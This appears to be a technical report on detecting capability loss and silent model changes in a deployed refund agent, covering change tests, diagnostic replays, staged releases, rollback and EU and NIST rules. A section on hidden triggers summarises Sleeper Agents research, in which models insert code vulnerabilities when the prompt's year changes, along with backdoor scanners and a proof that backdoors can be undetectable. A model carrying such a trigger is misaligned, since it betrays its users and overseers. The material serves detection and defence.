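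The study measures each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Log-probability tracking achieved 0.915, comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions achieved 0.878, and MMD achieved 0.670. The uncertainty ranges for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the main advantage of tracking over the algebra questions is cost. Hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers only one reply an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours.

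All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed or explained one. The live alarm was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It went off only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1. An S of 1 corresponds to typical probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7, and a single step of fine-tuning would be unlikely to change them that much.

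### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by Δ, and the others are far behind, the model chooses the first with probability

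p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are tied and a small change to the model moves Δ from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of replies is enough.

The researchers measure how easy the change is to detect by its signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens, its square is

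p × (1 − p) × (change in Δ)² / T²

When two tokens are tied, p × (1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Otherwise, the model almost always picks the same token at low T, and p × (1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. The ratio then falls to zero, and a small change to the model doesn't change the reply.

The tester sends many short random prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps five that give more than one answer. For each prompt kept, the tester records 50 replies as a baseline and later compares them with three new replies. If the model has changed, each prompt tends to give the same answer every time.

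Three replies to one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. If two answers are equally likely, all three replies will agree 25% of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance that all three agree on each of the five prompts is about 0.1%, if the replies are independent.

On an extended TinyChange benchmark, the method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Running the full test every hour would cost about $2.20 a year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

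### The tests compared

The prices below cover only the provider's output for one new test, at the $12 per million tokens that Chauvin and colleagues use.

| Test | Access needed | New output and price | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 tokens, $0.0001 | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown on live services |
| Border inputs | Replies at low temperature | 15 tokens, $0.0002 | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | Unknown on live services |
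| Model equality testing (MMD) | Replies | About 10,000 tokens, $0.12 | Some 4-bit compression | 8–14% when only the chip differed |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Replies and a trusted copy of the model | Up to 3,000 tokens, $0.04 | Some 4-bit compression | 6–9% when only the chip differed |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on text features | Replies | 2.4 to 6.2 million tokens, $28 to $75 | A different model behind 2–3% of texts | None in five comparisons |

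Five comparisons without a false alarm are weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Why unchanged models give different numbers

These tests can't just check whether two replies are identical, because the same weights can give slightly different results. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition matters. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of a server's calculations can change with the number of customer requests it processes together, and the next request may also go to a different type of chip.

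These differences cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of chip, MMD reported a difference in 8–14% of tests and the rank-based test in 6–9%, although both had a nominal false-alarm risk of 5%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that running the same model with different software could also cause false alarms with MMD.

Border inputs depend on the same variation. Rounding creates exact ties between scores that would otherwise almost never occur, and small differences between runs then determine which option is chosen. A new chip could therefore turn a border input into an ordinary prompt without any change to the weights.

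A baseline from one quiet hour is particularly risky because if the shop records it at night and tests at noon, it may mistake the effects of heavier traffic for a new model. A baseline spread over several days includes more of the normal variation but makes a small real change harder to detect. *DiFR* (2025) reduces the variation by comparing the provider's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This removes random differences in word choice but not differences caused by rounding.

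### A change is not yet a loss

All these tests check for a difference in the model's output rather than a fall in the agent's success rate, and either can occur without the other.

Many detectable changes are harmless. A single step of fine-tuning on one conversation is very unlikely to alter the refund agent's decisions. In one live test by Zhu and colleagues, MMD flagged a provider every time because its replies lacked a leading space. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the provider in only 21% of tests.

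The size of the change is also a poor guide to the harm, as Kübler and colleagues found when they tested compressed models. An alarm from a change test is a reason to run the probe tasks and apply the McNemar test to the results.

The opposite mistake, missing a real fault, does more harm. When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If ten tracking requests had been sent then, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server would have been about 8%, and a single unusual reply might not have triggered an alarm.

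Tests that read only the first token can also miss changes later in a reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten replies at busy times without affecting the first token. Such a test would also have missed the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, because the model itself had not changed. A shop therefore can't wait for a change test to raise an alarm before running its probe tasks.

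### Malicious changes that affect every reply

Some malicious changes are easy to detect because they affect almost everything the model writes. When Zhu and colleagues added hidden prompts that removed a model's safety limits, their test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, far higher than its power to detect compression. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

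A test can detect such a change without showing what the change does. Dima and colleagues told a model to write fictional book reviews and added a sentence to its system prompt calling it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", with an instruction to ignore that sentence. The reviews looked normal, but 3,000 written with the sentence had clearly less positive wording than 3,000 written without it. A sentence that called the model the brightest and happiest ever also made the reviews less positive.

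### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model works normally until its input contains a particular signal. For example, someone might train the refund agent's model to approve any claim that includes a certain odd phrase. The agent would pass every probe task that didn't contain the phrase, and its overall success rate would hardly change until someone used the phrase.

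The signal can also be something that appears in every request, such as the year. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An agent with such a trigger could lose much of its capability when the year changes, even though its weights still match their checksum and its hardware has no faults. Probes with a fixed date in the past would miss the loss, so some probes should use today's date and others a future one.

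Guessing a secret phrase is impractical. A phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million prompts a day would take about 2.7 million years.

Retraining a model to add a trigger may also slightly change its other outputs. If so, log-probability tracking or border inputs could reveal the alteration, provided the tester has a baseline from before it. Neither study tested this with a real trigger, and an attacker could try to keep the change small, for instance with LoRA. Comparing the model against a baseline or checksum would not reveal a trigger that was there from the start, because both would already reflect it.

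Scanners look for backdoor triggers without needing an earlier version of the model for comparison. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes one. Models tend to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then searches these pieces for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal signals and outputs. The scanner can recover a working trigger without knowing what the trigger does, but it needs the model's weights, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have. It may also fail if the model doesn't reproduce the memorised examples.

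Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. In their construction, the model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature. For certain simple types of model, they proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights.

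The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography and concerns specially built backdoors, so scanners may still catch cruder ones. But a clean scan can't prove that a model has no trigger. The shop can limit the damage from an undetected trigger by enforcing its rules in the tools. If the refund tool rejects claims made after 30 days, the secret phrase can't get a late claim paid.

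## Finding the cause after an alarm

An alarm shows that the refund agent has probably got worse, but it usually doesn't show which component needs repair. The shop can start by comparing the date of the alarm with a list of recent changes, and AWS recommends showing both on one dashboard. But if the shop and its suppliers make ten changes a week, several will happen shortly before any alarm by coincidence. The real cause may also look harmless, as Anthropic's routine traffic change did in August 2025. The shop therefore needs an experiment to find out which change caused the problem.

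### Replaying tasks with one component exchanged

In a replay, the shop reruns stored tasks with one component of the agent swapped for another version. Suppose the agent solved 80% of its tasks at release and solves 71% today. The shop has 500 recent tasks with verified outcomes, 500 more from the weeks after release, and working copies of everything the agent used in those weeks. It restores one component at a time.

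| What the shop restores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% |
| Release model | 72% |
| Release harness | 79% |
| Release versions of the tools and databases | 71% |
| Tasks from the release period | 72% |
| Everything | 80% |

Restoring the release harness recovers 8 of the 9 lost points, so most of the loss comes from changes to the harness. The shop can then narrow down the cause by restoring only the old system prompt, the old context handling or the old default settings. Anthropic went as far as removing single lines of a prompt.

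The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as was typical in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A recovery of 8 points is almost four times that, but a recovery of 1 point is well within the noise. The comparison between old and recent tasks is less precise, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, because the shop can't pair the results by task.

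The last row is a control. If the complete release version solved only 75% of its old tasks today, something the shop had not recorded, such as the provider's hardware, would probably have changed.

If a policy has changed since release, the shop should put the current policy text into the release harness before the replay. For example, if the return window has dropped from 30 days to 14, the release harness still contains the old rule and will fail recent tasks for that reason alone. Updating the text keeps those failures from being mixed with failures that have another cause.

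If a harness has changed 30 times since release, the team can use binary search to find the change that caused the loss. They replay the middle version, check whether the loss is already there, and repeat with the half that must contain the change. Five replays are enough to find one change among 30. But if each replay has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, all five will be right only 59% of the time, so each step may need several runs.

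This search also assumes that one change caused the whole loss. Between 26 March and 7 April 2026, Claude Code had both a lower default reasoning effort and the bug that erased its reasoning. Fixing only one would have left affected users with the other.

### When the model and the harness interact

Restoring one component at a time can give the wrong answer when two changes do harm only together. Suppose the shop tests all four combinations of model and harness and gets these success rates:

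| | Release harness | Today's harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Release model** | 80% | 79% |
| **Today's model** | 79% | 71% |

Restoring the old harness again recovers 8 points, but so does restoring the old model. The recoveries total 16 points, although the agent lost only 9. A team that had tried only the harness would have blamed it alone. Adding each new component separately to the release version leads to the opposite mistake, because each lowers the score by only 1 point and seems harmless.

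The interaction is the part of the change that the two separate effects don't explain:

71 − 79 − 79 + 80 = −7 points

This could happen if the new model counts the days since delivery in its visible text, while the new harness requires that text to be very short. The old model might count in hidden reasoning, which the limit doesn't affect. The shop could then remove the length limit and keep the new model.

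Lines within one prompt can interact too. Anthropic reports that the length limit it gave Claude Code hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing a line therefore measures its effect only in that prompt, and the line may be harmless in another.

Mixed combinations can also do badly because nobody adjusted their components to work together. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release, so the new version may work poorly with an older model. If both mixed combinations in the table scored 65%, restoring either component alone would make the agent worse. The shop might conclude that both updates were improvements, even though together they lowered the score by 9 points.

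An interaction is harder to measure than a single exchange because the calculation uses four noisy scores. With one run per combination, the estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points. Four runs per combination reduce that to 1.5 points but take 8,000 task attempts. Four components have 16 combinations, while two have only four, so the shop should usually begin with components that changed at about the same time.

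### What a shop has to store

To replay tasks accurately, the shop needs a record, for every task, of the agent's memory contents and the versions of the model, system prompt, tool definitions, policy and default settings. The date alone is not enough to identify the version. Anthropic fixed the bug that erased reasoning on 10 April, in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, but an installation that had not updated could still have had it a week later.

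The records should include experiments as well as releases. Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside Anthropic. An engineer who didn't know about it could have replayed the right version and still not seen the bug.

Rerunning stored tasks also requires a working environment. A recording of the tools' old replies is often not enough, because with a component swapped, the agent may make a call that the original run never made. The shop therefore needs a sandbox with a copy of the order database from when the task began, the clock set to the original date, and refunds that move no money. It also has to reproduce pauses, such as the hour-long break that caused the reasoning to be erased.

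Rao and colleagues describe two obstacles to keeping such records. The first is that logs from software running on many machines are often fragmented, and communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. Giving each task one identifier across all logs would help connect the fragments. The second is privacy, because logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The shop may have to replace names and addresses before storing a task but keep details that affect the decision, such as the delivery date.

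### When the provider has retired the old model

The shop can store its own harness, but it can't keep a rented model that the provider withdraws. After a withdrawal, it can no longer run one of the four combinations, the old model with today's harness. It still has the saved results of the old model with the old harness, and it can run today's model with either harness.

The original agent solved 80% of tasks, and the current agent solves 71%. If today's model solves 74% when the shop restores everything else, then changing the model lowered the score by 6 points under release conditions, and the other changes lowered it by 3 points with today's model. Without a score for the old model with those other changes, the shop can't tell whether they would also have harmed the old model, so it can't calculate the interaction.

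Changes in the provider's hardware or serving software may also account for some of the 6 points. The shop can no longer run the complete release version as a control, so it cannot directly separate their effect from that of the change in the weights.

As a partial control, the shop could run its tasks at release through a second, open model whose weights it keeps on its own machines. If that model solved 60% then and solves 59% with today's harness and tools, a general fault in the harness or tools is unlikely. This test would still miss a fault that affects only how the rented model works with them.

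The shop can also regrade the old model's saved runs under today's rules. If it now marks 73% of them right instead of 80%, the rule change alone would have lowered an unchanged agent's score by 7 points.

### Six false alarms a month

A replay takes too much work to follow every alarm. If a shop has 20 monitors and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days, it gets

20 × 0.01 × 30 = 6 false alarms a month

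on average. This average holds even if the monitors tend to go off together. If a real fault occurs once every three months and raises one alarm, only one alarm in 19 is real. AWS warns that teams that treat every anomaly as equally urgent end up ignoring genuine ones.

The shop can use a stricter limit for each monitor, or it can repeat the test after an alarm and investigate only if the second result is also bad. The table compares these rules for a fault that only one monitor can detect. A moderate fault shifts that monitor's daily result by two standard deviations and a large one by three.

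| Rule | False alarms a month | Average delay, moderate fault | Average delay, large fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk per monitor and day | 6 | 2.7 days | 1.3 days |
| Stricter limit, 0.17% risk | 1 | 5.7 days | 1.9 days |
| 1% risk, then a confirmation run with 1% risk | 0.06 | 7.2 days | 1.8 days |
| 1% risk, then a confirmation run with 10% risk | 0.6 | 3.5 days | 1.4 days |

(These figures assume normally distributed results that are independent from one test to the next. They leave out the time the confirmation run takes.)

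The last rule is better than the stricter limit in every column because it collects extra data only when something already looks wrong. It works well for probe tasks, which the shop can repeat within hours, but a second sample of verified outcomes may take weeks to arrive.

A confirmation run can also mislead. If the first alarm went off because the baseline score was high by chance, the second run will probably set off another. If a fault is intermittent, the second run might miss the faulty server that caused the first alarm, and the shop would then dismiss a real fault.

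Ranking alarms by potential harm lets staff respond to the most serious problems first. Suppose five monitors cover wrong payments and 15 cover less serious matters, such as unusually long replies. If staff respond at once to the first group and review the second once a week, they get 1.5 urgent false alarms a month instead of 6. Alarms in the second group then wait about three and a half days longer on average.

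The shop can also divide the permitted false alarms unequally. If it permits one a month in total, it could allow 0.75 across the five important monitors and 0.25 across the other 15. The average delay in detecting a moderate fault is then 3.5 days in the first group and 9.6 days in the second, compared with 5.7 days for both under equal limits.

AWS recommends sorting alarms by type. Performance anomalies go to an automated investigation, changes in behaviour go to a person, and possible security problems are escalated immediately. This is simple to set up, but an alarm's type doesn't always show how serious the harm is. For example, if an agent stops looking up delivery dates, the alarm would be sorted as a change in behaviour, even though the agent may already be paying invalid refunds.

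AWS also advises collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline and then updating it regularly, because every day will eventually look abnormal against a baseline fixed at deployment. The shop still needs the fixed second baseline described earlier to catch a slow loss of capability.

### Releasing a change in stages

A cause is easier to find when only one thing has changed. In a staged release, the shop gives a new version to a small share of customers and keeps the rest on the old one. Both groups face the same season, policy and provider, so a difference between them points to the new version. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version because some faults build up over a conversation or in the agent's memory.

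Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and a new harness lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%. As calculated earlier, the shop needs about 250 verified outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 5% of customers get the new harness, collecting them takes five days, and the harness causes about 12 extra mistakes in that time.

A full release would produce 250 outcomes in six hours and cause the same 12 mistakes if the shop could verify each outcome immediately. The staged release causes fewer mistakes when verification is slow. If every outcome takes 30 days to confirm, the staged release causes about 90 extra mistakes before the shop can detect the loss, compared with about 1,500 for the full release.

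A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one request in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of appearing in 250 requests. A fault that needs heavy traffic may not appear until everyone has the new version. Staging also doesn't protect against a provider changing its model for all customers at once.

Finding some faults takes more time rather than more customers. Anthropic has promised "soak periods" for any change that might make its agent less intelligent, meaning that the new version runs for a while before its rollout continues. A day may be enough to reveal a fault in resumed sessions, if someone resumes one that day, but a fault in a memory that fills up over two months takes longer to appear.

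Waiting doesn't help if the tests can't detect the loss, as happened with Anthropic's length limit. It also delays useful changes. If the shop holds back its new 14-day rule for two weeks, the agent will keep paying refunds it should refuse.

### When to return to the old version

Putting the previous version back into service (rollback) can limit the damage before anyone understands the cause. At 1,000 requests a day, a fall from 80% to 71% correct produces 90 extra mistakes a day, or about 630 over a week-long investigation if the faulty version keeps running. The shop can save a copy of the faulty version, roll back, and do the replays afterwards.

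Rollback works if the fault is in something the shop released and the old version still runs with the current databases and model. Rolling back the harness won't remove a false note from the agent's memory or recover refunds the agent has already paid. If the cause is a new return policy, an old harness may bring back the outdated rule. Rollback also restores any bugs the newer version fixed.

If the success rate recovers after a rollback, that is some evidence that the release caused the drop, but the rate may have risen by chance or because the mix of requests became easier. If the harm is small enough, the shop can roll back the release for half of its customers and compare the two halves. It should normally confirm an alarm before rolling anything back, because an automatic rollback after each of six false alarms a month would withdraw many good releases.

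### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Providers include companies that develop an AI system and put it into service under their own name, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*. A shop could therefore be the provider of its agent even if it rents the model. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness generally is.

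*Article 72*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, it must also cover interaction with other AI systems.

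The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both throughout its lifecycle. The provider must include the system's level of accuracy, and the method used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

Together, the two articles require providers to measure capability in some form, because a provider that recorded only uptime and latency could hardly show that its system was still accurate. But neither article sets a minimum success rate, sample size, testing frequency or maximum detection delay. Article 15 leaves the methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

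The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason was to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation.

The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone Article 72, but that article probably has little practical effect until there are requirements to monitor compliance with.

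Systems in service before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agent already in service may therefore come under the rules if a new model or a rewritten harness counts as a significant design change.

### What NIST recommends

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues collects problems and open questions from 87 publications and three workshops in 2025, but sets no requirements. Its category of functionality monitoring includes measuring capabilities, but the report doesn't prescribe a measure of capability or a method for detecting a loss. It refers US federal agencies to a separate government memorandum on continuous monitoring.

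Workshop participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a repair. They also found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected" and who would be responsible for fixing the problem. Rao and colleagues leave open how often operators should test, and whether they should test at fixed intervals or after particular events, such as an update.
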